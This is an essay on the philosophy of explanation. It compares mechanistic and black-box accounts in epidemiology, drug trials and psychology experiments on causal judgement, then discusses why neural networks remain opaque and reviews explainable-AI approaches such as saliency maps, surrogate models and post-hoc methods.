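DiMarco says that wishful intelligibility "occurs when scientists misjudge the limitations of certain features of an explanation". In the breast cancer case, the feature is the list of intermediate causes. The list doesn't show where all the links hold at once or what other pathways exist. Scientists who overlook these limitations will expect the list to help them more than it can.

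This differs from Trout's counterfeit understanding, which comes from accepting a false explanation. Someone can believe only true things about every link in a chain and still misjudge how useful the chain will be.

DiMarco thinks wishful intelligibility is a new reason to prefer black-box explanations in some contexts. Savitz and Broadbent defended black boxes mainly for cases where nobody knows the steps yet. Her reason also applies when the steps are known, because leaving them out can make an explanation better.

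Suppose good studies had shown directly that living in a run-down neighbourhood raises a woman's risk of dying of breast cancer. An official who knew only this would have no reason to think that the added risk disappears wherever women have plenty of friends, or to spend her whole budget on meeting places and none on clinics. To find out whether the relationship held in her own city, she would have to look for studies of similar cities, which she should do anyway.

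DiMarco prefers black boxes only in some contexts. She says that intermediate causes are an unreliable guide to usefulness, but they may still often be useful. Her argument is about using an explanation, so it gives no reason to keep the box closed to someone who simply wants to know how smoke damages DNA.

A black box has a drawback too. The official who doesn't know the steps can't think of meeting places or better mammograms as ways to help, so she can only change the neighbourhood as a whole or move people out of it. Knowing the steps helps people think of what to try, even if it doesn't help them much in predicting where it will work.

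### A heart drug trial

People can also be wrong about whether a chain produces its effect at all. For example, doctors mistakenly expected the heart drugs mentioned above to prevent sudden deaths by stopping extra heartbeats.

*Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) reported results from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which tested this. According to the Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, the investigators included only patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, then randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. So they had checked the first link for every patient.

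The investigators stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count after an average of ten months:

| | Patients | Deaths | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encainide or flecainide | 755 | 63 | 8.3% |
| Placebo | 743 | 26 | 3.5% |

That is about one extra death for every 21 patients who took the drugs. Wiki Journal Club reports that deaths from irregular heartbeats and cardiac arrests, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, occurred in 5.7 percent of patients on the drugs and 2.2 percent of those on placebo. A second trial, of the drug moricizine, also ended early.

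CAST is strong evidence that a plausible mechanism can suggest the wrong conclusion, but it doesn't directly support DiMarco's argument. She is concerned with how widely a real relationship holds, while CAST tested whether the drugs saved lives at all, and they didn't. Her argument also applies to chains whose links are all well supported, but the doctors had never established that suppressing extra beats would prevent deaths.

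The trial does have something in common with her third premise. The doctors considered one pathway from the drugs to survival. The drugs must also have affected survival in some other way, or else suppressing the beats was itself harmful. A chain that leaves out a pathway can therefore mislead people about both where a treatment works and whether it helps or harms.

### Can the links justify more confidence?

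DiMarco holds that knowing the links can't by itself justify more confidence that a relationship is stable. This is partly right. Whether the pollutant causes the disease in city 7 depends on the people and conditions there, not on whether anyone knows about inflammation. Adding that step to the explanation doesn't make the relationship hold in more places.

But people's estimates of stability can be too low, and learning about the links can justify raising them. Suppose an official knows that the pollutant causes the disease in city 6 but knows nothing about the other nine cities. She cautiously estimates a 20 percent chance that it does so in each of them. She then learns that link A holds in 8 of the ten cities and link B in 6. The chain must therefore hold in at least 4 cities, including at least 3 besides city 6. If no other pathway cancels the effect, the average chance across the other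 nine is at least 3 in 9, or 33 percent. She should raise her estimate, even though nobody has measured the disease in any more cities.

So DiMarco's claim needs a qualification. The links can justify more confidence if people know how widely each one holds, if the links hold widely enough that they must overlap, and if no other pathway cancels the effect.

These conditions are hard to meet. A study that finds a link in one group of people usually reveals little about how many other groups it holds in. Longer chains also need links that hold more widely. With five links, each would have to hold in more than 80 percent of settings to guarantee that all five hold together in at least one. DiMarco's caution is reasonable for the chain from neighbourhoods to tumours, which has several links and relies on evidence from rodents, students and one city.

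In IARC's evaluation of benzo[a]pyrene, knowing the steps justified more confidence that it causes cancer in people. But IARC didn't rely only on evidence for each step, because animal studies had already shown the whole process, from exposure to cancer.

### Would better evidence solve the problem?

*Wishful Intelligibility, Black Boxes, and Epidemiological Explanation* has only five citations in Scopus, and there seems to be no direct published reply to it. The best objections to its argument come from philosophers who were writing about mechanisms for other reasons.

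Illari, who clarified the Russo–Williamson thesis, thinks people should demand better evidence of mechanisms. On this view, doctors should have tested the second link before they prescribed the heart drugs. Perhaps the researchers in Chicago should likewise do more work on each of their links.

DiMarco replies that better evidence for the links doesn't remove the problem. In the ten cities, both teams could have run perfect studies, and people who combined the results would still have been wrong about all six cities. The mistake is inferring the whole relationship from the links.

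This is a good answer if "better evidence" means stronger studies of one link at a time. But someone who agrees with Illari could ask for a different kind of evidence, such as studies that measure every link in the same people and look for other pathways. These studies would deal with both of DiMarco's errors, but they would also remove the need to use the chain for prediction. Researchers who measured the neighbourhood, hormones and cancers of the same women in a new city would find out directly whether neighbourhood and cancer were related there. This problem is close to Steel's extrapolator's circle, and his solution of checking only the steps most likely to differ has the same weakness here as it did with animals.

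### When mechanisms help and when they harm

Broadbent seems at first to disagree with DiMarco about stability. In *Inferring causation in epidemiology*, he writes that how widely people can generalise a relationship seems "directly linked" to how well they understand the mechanism. For example, he says that because doctors know how paracetamol relieves pain, they can tell in which circumstances it will work and what else it will do.

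Paracetamol is a surprising example, since pharmacologists have long disagreed about how it relieves pain. Doctors can predict where it will work largely because so many different people have taken it. That is a good reason to be confident that its effect is stable, but it is black-box evidence because it doesn't show how the drug works.

Broadbent also thinks that knowing a mechanism can help people foresee side effects. Doctors gave surgical patients beta blockers, which appeared to reduce deaths from heart attacks. Later studies found that the drugs increased deaths overall, because more patients died of strokes and other conditions. Someone who understood everything the drugs did in the body might have foreseen this, but knowing only the chain from beta blockers to fewer heart attacks would not have been enough. Much of the apparent disagreement between Broadbent and DiMarco arises because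 he has in mind a mechanism that people understand well enough to see its other effects, while she is worried about a single chain.

Broadbent also describes cases in which a belief about mechanisms did harm. Many nineteenth-century doctors thought that bad air, or miasma, spread disease. John Snow collected evidence door to door that cholera came from the water supply. Ignaz Semmelweis found that women in one of two wards in a Vienna hospital were dying of childbed fever because medical students examined them with dirty hands. Other doctors resisted both conclusions, mainly because they saw no plausible mechanism, and people died as a result. Snow and Semmelweis had good evidence for the causes, even though both seem to have been wrong about the mechanism.

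Stomach ulcers are closer to what DiMarco has in mind, because the step doctors knew about, acid damaging the stomach lining, was real. But in many patients a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, causes the excess acid. Researchers described the effect of acid in detail without finding the bacterium. They even doubted that bacteria could be involved, because they thought nothing could live in so much acid. Barry Marshall, one of the discoverers, drank a solution containing the bacteria, developed inflammation of the stomach, and recovered after taking antibiotics.

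Broadbent concludes that knowing a mechanism can make people think they understand a disease better than they do. This is close to DiMarco's idea of wishful intelligibility, though Broadbent wrote ten years earlier. DiMarco adds an account of one particular error, which is misjudging how widely the relationship holds.

In *Mechanisms, good and bad*, Kincaid (2021) argues that mechanisms can be useful, essential or harmful depending on the case. He focuses mostly on the social sciences and on how researchers find out whether one thing causes another. They often do this by comparing people who are alike in other respects, which they call controlling for those respects. Kincaid shows that controlling for as much as possible can go badly wrong.

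Suppose smoking caused lung cancer only by damaging DNA. If researchers compared smokers with non-smokers who had the same DNA damage, the two groups would get lung cancer equally often, and smoking would look harmless. Controlling for an intermediate cause removes the effect researchers are trying to measure.

Researchers also make a mistake if they control for something that both the cause and the effect bring about. Smoking makes people cough, and so does lung cancer. If researchers studied only people with a cough, the non-smokers among them would be coughing for some other reason, which for some would be cancer. Smoking would then look less dangerous than it is. Kincaid points out that researchers who use these methods therefore need to know which variables are *not* part of the mechanism, and they can know this without knowing the mechanism.

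Finding an intermediate cause can also strengthen the evidence that one thing causes another. Suppose a critic says that smoking and lung cancer are correlated only because some gene causes both. Researchers then find that DNA damage is correlated with smoking and with cancer. The critic now has to find a gene that explains all of these correlations, which is harder.

Kincaid's general advice is that evidence about a mechanism matters most when a causal claim depends heavily on that mechanism and has little other support, provided the evidence is strong. It matters least when the claim has plenty of other support and little is known about the mechanism. This is sensible, but whoever is judging the case must still decide how far these conditions hold.

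He discusses whether an effect exists, not whether it extends to other populations, though he suspects that his arguments apply there too. His advice carries over fairly well to stability. If researchers have found a relationship in twenty very different countries, learning the steps should hardly change anyone's estimate of how stable it is. If they have studied it in only one country, the steps could matter a great deal, but the estimate will then depend on how well people know where each step holds. DiMarco's two errors are most likely to do damage in the one-country case, which is also where officials have most reason to want the steps.

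Her argument also depends on a claim about psychology. She shows that people *could* misjudge how stable a relationship is when they learn about intermediate causes, but not how often they do. The breast cancer model is one example, and even there the researchers said that other pathways existed. Only experiments can show whether the mistake is common, by comparing how widely people expect the relationship to hold when they have learned the steps and when they haven't.

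## Experiments on how added causal detail changes people's judgements

DiMarco says that people can misjudge an explanation when they learn its intermediate causes. Psychologists have tested several related claims using different measures. In some experiments people rate how well they understand something or how good an explanation is. In others they judge how strong a causal relationship is or choose what to do about a problem.

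### How well people think they understand a zipper

Ylikoski relied on Rozenblit and Keil's 2002 experiments, in which people lost some confidence in their understanding once they tried to explain how things worked. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. They wrote step-by-step explanations of four, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

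Any hard test might make people more modest, so Rozenblit and Keil also asked about other kinds of knowledge. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of national capitals, film plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

*Folkscience* (Keil, 2003) attributes the difference to several features that only explanatory understanding has. One plausible cause is that explanations have no obvious end. Someone who thinks she knows the capital of Peru can check by trying to name it. But an explanation of a zipper can always go deeper, so she may think of the first step and assume that she knows the rest. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people also confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts work. A person who can't connect her phone to a speaker may ask "How does this work?" when she wants instructions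 rather than an account of radio waves.

These experiments measure only the feeling of understanding. They suggest that people can have this feeling about a black-box explanation simply because they haven't noticed that steps are missing.

Schools can teach students to notice black boxes in explanations. Livni Alcasid and Haskel-Ittah (2026), in *Supporting Students' Mechanistic Reasoning Through Black-Box Pedagogy*, studied a course unit in which students repeatedly looked for black boxes and asked questions about them. Before the unit, most students explained cancer by saying it was correlated with a cancer-causing agent. Afterwards they mentioned DNA damage and abnormal proteins. A small group who made posters about diseases could also give reasons for leaving some black boxes unexplained. But comparing answers before and after the unit can't separate the effect of discussing black boxes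 from the effect of learning more biology.

### Twins and tsunamis

Vasil and Lombrozo (2022), in *Explanations and Causal Judgments Are Differentially Sensitive to Covariation and Mechanism Information*, tested what happens when people are given the steps instead of having to produce them. They ran five experiments with 1,730 people in total. In the first, 492 people read about unexpected relationships. One described a survey that asked 160 people in a coastal town whether they were raising twins and whether they had noticed an approaching tsunami early. A table showed how many people fell into each group. In some versions, parents of twins were hardly more likely than anyone else to notice the tsunami early, and in others all of them did and nobody else did.

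Half the participants also read about a possible mechanism, which was that parents of twins see two very similar things side by side every day, so they become good at noticing small differences, including changes in their surroundings that precede a tsunami.

Some participants rated how strong the causal relationship was, others how good the explanation was, and others how well they felt they understood it, all on scales from 1 to 9. Adding the mechanism raised all three ratings, with the average for explanations rising from 4.61 to 5.29. The survey data had a much larger effect. Explanations averaged 3.01 when the table showed almost no relationship and 6.43 when it showed a perfect one.

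Vasil and Lombrozo suspected that their long training session on reading tables had drawn attention away from the mechanism, so they shortened it in an experiment with 251 people. This time, including the mechanism raised ratings of explanations by 1.04 points and ratings of understanding by 0.91, but ratings of causal strength by only 0.44.

Some participants read a vaguer version, which said only that raising twins might change how people process patterns and "eventually lead to" better detection. This version made no clear difference in one experiment but made explanations seem better in two others. Craver warned that filler terms such as "triggers" can hide gaps in an explanation, and these results suggest that readers sometimes prefer explanations that contain them.

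People also rated explanations higher when they included a mechanism, even if the data showed little or no relationship to explain. In an earlier version of the paper, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo report that in the first experiment a mechanism raised ratings by 1.29 points when the table showed almost no relationship, and by only 0.13 when it showed a perfect one. They think this difference was due to chance, because it didn't recur. In the experiment with 251 people, the mechanism helped about equally whether or not the data supported the relationship, so it apparently made up for some of the missing evidence.

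Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor found in 2016 that people preferred explanations containing lower-level information, even when it did nothing to explain the phenomenon. Franklin-Hall's vibrating membrane, which has no effect on what the neuron does next, would be this kind of detail. Müller (2026), in *Treating symptoms or root causes*, cites the 2016 study as evidence that detail can give people a false sense of understanding. But Müller also cites research in which people who rarely question their first intuitions liked products or other options less as the explanations of them became more detailed.

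### Why a discovered step can make a cause seem weaker

Participants had little reason to believe in the link between twins and tsunamis. In *Interpolating causal mechanisms*, Stephan, Tentori and colleagues (2021) instead studied what happens when people already have evidence of a relationship and then learn about a step between the cause and the effect.

Stephan and colleagues ran seven experiments in which participants received data about a cause and an effect, and then heard about follow-up research. Some learned that the cause produced the effect directly, and others that it did so through an intermediate cause, which was part of the mechanism. Both groups had identical data about how the cause and effect went together. Yet in all seven experiments, people who learned about the intermediate cause judged the probability linking the original cause to the effect to be lower. The researchers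 call this the "paradox of knowing more".

A made-up example shows why this is a mistake. Suppose researchers expose 100 mice to a chemical and 80 develop tumours. They later discover that the chemical works only by raising the level of a certain protein. The protein rose in 90 of the mice, and 80 of those 90 developed tumours. The probability that an exposed mouse develops a tumour is then

90/100 × 80/90 = 80/100,

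exactly as before. The protein was already doing its work when the researchers first counted the tumours, so discovering it doesn't make the chemical any less dangerous.

Suppose pressing a switch lights a lamp 80 percent of the time, and an engineer adds a relay to the circuit that works 90 percent of the time. If the relay fails independently of everything else, the lamp will light only 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 percent of the time, because the circuit now has another part that can fail.

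Stephan and colleagues think that people often confuse these two situations, treating a newly discovered protein as if someone had inserted it, like the relay. This is wrong for natural things such as animals and chemicals, which don't start working differently because someone has studied them. The seven experiments tested several implications of this account.

Both groups had the same data, so the gap can't be due to different evidence about the cause and effect. But the experiments didn't quite compare a filled-in explanation with a black box, because a black-box explanation leaves open whether there are steps in between, and one group learned that the link was direct. Some of the gap could have arisen because this reassured them that nothing could go wrong between cause and effect.

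The mistake is understandable because longer chains usually do have more ways to fail, as Woodward points out. Müller also cites research by Peter White suggesting that people expect effects to fade as they pass from one cause to the next, even when the effects don't fade. This expectation is reasonable for someone who knows only the separate links, but it misleads people when researchers have already measured the relationship between the first cause and the final effect, as they had with the 100 mice.

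Branches can have a similar effect. *The perceived dilution of causal strength* (Stephan, Engelmann and Waldmann, 2023) found that people judged a cause's link to each effect to be weaker when the cause had more effects, as if its power had to be shared out. This happened with variables that come in degrees, such as the amount of a hormone, but not with ones that are either present or absent.

In Vasil and Lombrozo's experiments, though, adding a mechanism made people think a cause was stronger. This is probably because those participants doubted the relationship existed, and the steps made it more believable. Stephan's participants had good evidence of a relationship, so the steps could only give them new reasons for doubt. If this is right, learning about BPDE might have helped convince someone in 1964 who doubted that smoking caused lung cancer, but it might make someone who already knew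 the size of the risk think the risk was slightly smaller.

None of this directly tests DiMarco's claim, because strength and stability are different. A pollutant could cause disease in only 1 percent of exposed people but do so in every city. Stephan's participants misjudged strength, and they could have done so without overlooking any other pathway or combining separate studies.

### When a distant cause still counts as an explanation

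Two experiments by Nagel and Stephan come closer to testing stability. In *Explanations in Causal Chains* (2016), they showed people a single specimen of an unknown kind, in which A always caused B and B always caused C. People judged that A was crucial for C. When people then learned that the mechanism didn't make C depend on A in other specimens of the same kind, they thought A was a worse explanation than before. Nagel and Stephan propose that a distant cause seems explanatory only if the mechanism keeps working when unimportant conditions change.

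*Causal Responsibility and Robust Causation* summarises similar findings from experiments about invented animals called Zelmos. Participants saw tables showing which Zelmos had eaten a certain plant and which had sore antennas. In one version, the plant's effect depended on whether the animals drank salty or fresh water. In another it didn't, but the average effect was the same. Participants were less willing to say that the plant caused sore antennas when its effect depended on the water.

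So people do care about stability, at least when they see the relevant evidence. Piecemeal causal inference usually lacks that evidence. Nagel and Stephan's participants treated A as crucial after seeing one specimen and changed their minds only when they learned about the failures. An official who reads about the chain from neighbourhoods to breast cancer may never hear about the cities where it doesn't hold.

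The kind of step also matters. Nagel and Stephan, in *Mediators or Alternative Explanations*, found that people tend to stop attributing an effect to its original cause when that cause works through someone's deliberate action. For example, someone who learns that cigarette advertising causes lung cancer by persuading people to smoke may attribute the cancer to the smokers' decisions instead of the advertising. If she were choosing policies, she might then overlook an advertising ban that would prevent some cancers.

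### Causal diagrams and everyday decisions

In 2020 Zheng and colleagues studied whether causal information helps people make decisions. They and several later teams gave people causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects, and asked what someone should do about problems with health, money or time. In a 2023 study by Kleinberg and Marsh, for example, participants chose the best way for a man to keep a healthy weight. The options were to do nothing because weight is genetic, to skip television commercials, to buy takeaway pizza, or to add vegetables to his weekend recipes.

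These experiments test how well people can use causal information, because some answers are better than others. According to Müller, people with diagrams often chose no better than people with no causal information. Adding even one or two unneeded variables to a simple diagram made people's choices worse, but highlighting the relevant variables removed the problem. Participants also considered things the diagrams left out, such as side effects and whether a plan was practical. This isn't necessarily a failing, since a good plan has to be one that people can carry out.

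Diagrams have done better in other tasks. In a study of diagnosis, they led both expert clinicians and novices to look for more informative symptoms, drawn from different causal chains instead of the same one. Diagrams also helped in some studies where people controlled a simulated system, such as a chemical plant, but not in others.

Müller thinks the everyday tasks were an unfair test of causal diagrams. Hardly anyone needs a diagram to reject pizza as a way to control weight, so extra steps could only make the choice harder. A fairer test would offer several plausible options that people could tell apart only by knowing how each one worked.

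### Choosing how to treat a horse's hoof

Müller's own test was about trimming horses' hooves. An overgrown hoof wall can act as a lever and crack the hoof, and bacteria then infect the crack. Disinfecting the crack treats the symptom, but the infection will return within days unless someone trims the overgrown wall.

Forty-seven people with no experience of hoof trimming watched a twelve-minute video about hooves, then worked on five hoof problems, each with a different amount of causal information. Every problem came with six possible treatments. One treated the symptom, two corrected a cause near the damage, one corrected a cause further back in the chain, on another part of the hoof, and two were useless or harmful. Participants rated each treatment from –5 to 5 and chose the one they thought best. The table shows how many chose each kind.

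| Information given | Symptom | Nearby cause (two options) | Distant cause | Useless or harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment only | 25 | 15 | 2 | 5 |
| Whether it helps | 18 | 28 | 1 | 0 |
| One main step | 22 | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Full chain | 22 | 16 | 9 | 0 |
| Full chain among other influences | 22 | 14 | 11 | 0 |

The black-box explanation alone (second row) was enough to stop anyone from choosing a useless or harmful treatment. But adding the steps helped people see the value of the distant treatment, which was at least as good as the nearby ones. Only one person chose it with the black-box explanation, while eleven chose it when they saw the full chain among other influences.

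But the steps didn't make people less likely to treat the symptom. Twenty-nine people chose to correct a cause of the infection with only the black-box explanation, and 25 did so in each of the three conditions with steps. The difference is too small to show that the steps did harm, but Müller had expected a clear improvement.

Some participants said afterwards that they had preferred the treatment with only one step between it and the problem. Disinfecting had one step, correcting a nearby cause had four or five, and correcting a distant one had seven or eight. Participants may therefore have been avoiding long chains rather than failing to see that the infection would come back. Choosing disinfectant also isn't clearly a mistake because, as Müller points out, an infected hoof may need disinfecting whatever other treatment it gets. Participants could pick only one treatment. A better test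 of use would let people choose a series of treatments and then show them whether the infection returned.

Ratings and choices also moved in different directions. The average rating of the four helpful treatments fell from 3.9 with the black-box explanation to 3.4 with the most detailed diagram. The distant treatment's rating barely changed, from 3.4 to 3.3, even though ten more people chose it. Müller would have missed this increase if he had asked only for ratings.

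The same kind of detail can therefore make an explanation more satisfying, make a cause seem weaker, and improve some decisions but not others. It seems most likely to improve a decision when people have to choose between plausible options that work in different ways. DiMarco's doctors and officials often face such choices, but they also have to judge whether a relationship holds in a new place, which none of these decision experiments asked people to do.

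## Why neural networks are opaque although every number in them is known

The developers of a neural network can read and change every number inside it, so unlike epidemiologists, they don't have to discover the steps between input and output. Philosophers still call such a model opaque because its users usually can't tell why it gives a particular output.

### What a neural network is

A neural network turns one list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, into another, such as scores for "cat" and "dog". It does this in layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its own weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed rule to the total. It then passes the result, called its activation, to the next layer.

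Training sets the weights. In the most common kind of training, the weights start as random numbers, and a program repeatedly compares the network's outputs with the right answers and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, notes that a network with hundreds of layers can have hundreds of millions of weights.

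A tiny example shows the difference between knowing the numbers and understanding them. Many staircases have a light with one switch downstairs and another upstairs. Let x₁ and x₂ be 1 if a switch is up and 0 if it is down. A network with three neurons can work out whether the light is on:

- h₁ = 1 if x₁ + x₂ is at least 1, and otherwise 0
- h₂ = 1 if x₁ + x₂ is at least 2, and otherwise 0
- light = 1 if h₁ – h₂ is at least 1, and otherwise 0

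| Downstairs switch | Upstairs switch | h₁ | h₂ | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| down | down | 0 | 0 | off |
| up | down | 1 | 0 | on |
| down | up | 1 | 0 | on |
| up | up | 1 | 1 | off |

Anyone can check this arithmetic without realising that the light is on when exactly one switch is up. Nobody can state a similarly simple rule for how a network recognises cats.

### A microprocessor with nothing hidden

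*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested whether complete data about the inside of a system is enough to understand it. The two researchers chose the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I computer, because engineers already understood how it worked, so the researchers would recognise a good answer. Another team had photographed the chip and worked out how its 3,510 transistors were connected. Jonas and Kording simulated the chip starting up the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, then studied the simulation with standard methods from brain research.

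In one test, Jonas and Kording disabled transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling some of the others stopped only one game, so a researcher might conclude that the chip contained a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading" because the transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add two numbers. The result probably wouldn't carry over to other games.

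On Woodward's account, such a transistor is a cause of Donkey Kong starting, and the experiment was cleaner than almost any in medicine. But people would misdescribe the transistor's job and expect the finding to hold more widely than it does.

The other methods also found real patterns that explained little. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel drawn on the screen, although those transistors did not directly set it. Another analysis picked out the chip's clock signal. But none of the methods produced the account that engineering students learn, in which the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and does arithmetic on numbers held in small stores called registers.

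This is good evidence that complete data isn't enough for understanding, but it doesn't show that understanding is impossible. Jonas and Kording say that disabling transistors would have taught them more if they had made the chip repeat a single operation. They also think the right hypothesis about the chip's structure would have been fairly easy to test. However, engineers designed the chip as separate parts with separate jobs. Nobody designs the inside of a trained network that way, so the network may not have such a tidy description.

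### How short a description could be

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, give a reason to doubt that filling in the steps of a black-box explanation makes it easier to understand. The code that defines and trains an image-recognising network can be written in fewer than 100 lines, and they say that they understand this code but not the millions of weights it produces. They think people can understand a system only if it has a compact description.

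Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a short list of rules for playing Go well. Researchers have compressed networks that recognise everyday objects, but they could not easily get below about 100,000 numbers, and people found the smaller networks no easier to read.

Lillicrap and Kording argue that neural networks are opaque because the world is full of facts that no general rule implies. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them. A network that has learned about balloons has to store these facts. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that researchers should concentrate on how networks learn, and they give the same advice to people who study brains.

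They may be right about whole networks, but they set a high standard by expecting a useful description to let someone write a powerful network directly, without training it. We don't usually expect an explanation of lung cancer to be detailed enough to build a lung. A network's mistaking a particular dog for a wolf might have a short, correct explanation, even if the network as a whole has no short description.

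A person could understand a neural network's training code perfectly and still not know which algorithm the network had learned. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (Kitouni, Nolte et al., 2024) notes that networks trained on simple arithmetic can learn different algorithms depending on their starting weights and settings.

Some networks seem to find compact solutions. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "grokking", in which for a long time a network seems only to memorise its training examples, then suddenly starts getting new ones right. Its internal complexity usually falls at the same time. The best-known cases are small networks doing arithmetic, which involves few arbitrary facts.

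### Three kinds of transparency

The philosopher Kathleen Creel helps to explain how a network can be open to inspection and still opaque. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes three things a person might know about a program:

- which algorithm it follows, which she calls functional transparency
- how the code carries out that algorithm, or structural transparency
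- what happened when a particular machine ran the code on particular data, or run transparency

A person can understand a program's algorithm, its code, or a particular run of it without understanding the other two. For example, cosmic rays can corrupt the data in a telescope on a high-altitude balloon. A scientist who knew the algorithm and the code perfectly could still miss the error, because it happened only in that run.

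People usually don't know the algorithm a neural network has learned, even when they know the one used to train it. Creel points out that someone with the weights and an image could trace every neuron's response and predict the output, but still not know why the network classified the image correctly or how much each neuron contributed.

Another philosopher, Paul Humphreys, suggested that a computation would become transparent if someone slowed it down enough to examine each step. Creel replies that checking a long program this way could take more than a lifetime. Even a person who finished might not see how the steps worked together. A doctor with a record of every molecule in a smoker's lungs would have the same difficulty.

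### Understanding the model and understanding the world

People may want to understand a network itself, or to use it to understand something else, such as a disease. Sullivan argues that opacity is mainly an obstacle to the first aim, and that the second is limited by "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to what it is supposed to represent.

Her main comparison is with the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Schelling placed two kinds of coin on a checkerboard. If more than 70 percent of a coin's neighbours were of the other kind, he moved it to the nearest empty square, and repeated this until there were no more coins to move. The board ended up segregated, even though a coin could stay where it was with only 30 percent of its neighbours of its own kind. This showed how mild preferences could segregate a city, but not that they had segregated any real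 one. Researchers later found limited evidence that such preferences contribute to segregation.

Programmers have written Schelling's model in many computer languages, and people can learn from it without knowing which one was used. But the model at first lacked evidence about real neighbourhoods. Sullivan thinks the situation is similar for *deep patient*, a neural network trained on the medical records of over 700,000 people. It predicted 78 conditions, including schizophrenia, and improved accuracy by 15 percent. Joel Dudley, one of its developers, said of such models that "we don't know how they work". Sullivan thinks the network still shows how it is possible to predict schizophrenia from past records. To explain why certain signs go with a disease, researchers need more evidence about the disease, which the exact weights won't provide.

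This is persuasive about the weights, but the comparison with Schelling is imperfect because everyone knew what his model proposed, so researchers knew what to look for in real cities. Nobody can look for evidence that *deep patient* has found the real causes of schizophrenia without some idea of what it has found. Opacity can therefore keep link uncertainty high. Critics of Sullivan similarly argue that people can't get explanatory understanding from a network they don't understand.

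Sullivan partly allows for this. She accepts that people would learn very little from a model if they knew only its inputs and outputs. But she thinks people know more than that about neural networks, because they know how training works and can use saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected the output. Such methods can reveal that a network distinguishes wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. But a saliency map is information about how the model works, so the best reading of her claim is that people need some knowledge of the model, though not all the details.

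In a later paper, *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, she adds that people need more transparency when a mistake would do more harm. A hospital would then need to know more about a network that diagnoses schizophrenia than a photographer would about one that sorts holiday pictures.

The comparison with Schelling is still under discussion. *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* (Jensen, 2026) treats machine learning models as what philosophers call phenomenological models, which describe how something behaves but not what produces the behaviour. The ideal gas law is a standard example. If trained networks are models of this kind, *deep patient* could help explain why doctors should have expected a particular patient to fall ill, but not why such patients generally do.

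People can sometimes learn about the world by looking inside a network. Kitouni and colleagues trained networks to reproduce data about atomic nuclei, then examined how the networks represented the data and found concepts that nuclear physicists already used. This suggests that looking inside networks could also reveal new ones. But physicists could recognise these concepts because they already knew them, and they would need independent evidence that a new concept was right.

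### How much detail an explanation of a network needs

In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli thinks an explanation of a network's decision can be good without being complete. He quotes and accepts the description of a network as a "mathematical glass box". Anyone can write down the calculation that led it to refuse a loan, but the applicant couldn't use that calculation to judge whether the refusal was fair.

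People normally justify decisions by giving their beliefs and aims. A judge might say that she gave a short sentence because she believed the offender was sorry. Nobody expects her to describe her neurons, and Zerilli puts human beings in the same class of complexity as neural networks. He argues that an explanation of roughly this kind will often be enough for an automated decision, provided it tracks how the system behaves. Otherwise, a plausible reason could have nothing to do with what the network did. His argument covers only whether a decision is justified. An engineer who wants to stop a network from making a certain mistake may need to know much more.

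In *Axe the X in XAI* (explainable AI), a chapter in a 2026 volume, Páez goes further. He thinks researchers should stop looking for scientific explanations of networks and help people understand them instead. Like de Regt and Ylikoski, he takes understanding to be an ability to use something successfully. He recommends surrogate models, simple models that roughly reproduce what a network does, such as short lists of if-then rules. Because they leave things out, they are never strictly true, but he thinks they can be "true enough".

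One of his examples is a list of rules that predicted strokes about as well as a more complex method. But the researchers learned those rules from patients' data, not from the behaviour of an opaque model, so the example supports replacing the opaque model at least as much as approximating it.

Páez also argues that the standard philosophical accounts of explanation don't apply to neural networks, but two of his reasons are unconvincing. On one account, explaining an event means deriving it from true laws and facts. Páez objects that nobody could confirm such an explanation of a network's output, because many different sets of weights would predict equally well, so nobody can verify the weights in the middle layers. This is a problem for someone who sees only the outputs, but anyone who has the model can read the weights. Páez also rejects mechanistic explanations because he thinks a network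 is a piece of mathematics and so contains no real causes. But a running network is a physical process, and changing an activation while it runs can change the output. That is enough for causation in Woodward's sense, and Páez himself says that an account like Woodward's would suit networks better than the mechanists' account.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) defends methods that explain a model after training by approximating its behaviour. One such method, LIME, fits a simple formula to the network's outputs for inputs similar to the one being explained. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects that these explanations must be wrong somewhere, since a perfectly faithful one would just be the original model. Oh cites a 2024 proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that some popular post-hoc methods can do no better than random guessing when people use them to infer how a network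 behaves.

Oh replies that scientists often learn from simplified models, provided they know the limits and test the results. In his main example, researchers trained networks to detect type 2 diabetes from images of pancreas tissue. Most accounts of the disease focus on beta cells, which make insulin, but the best network relied on other cells and nerve structures. The explanations also highlighted fat cells. The researchers then measured the tissue and found that clusters of hormone-producing cells were closer to fat cells in people with diabetes, after allowing for age, sex and weight.

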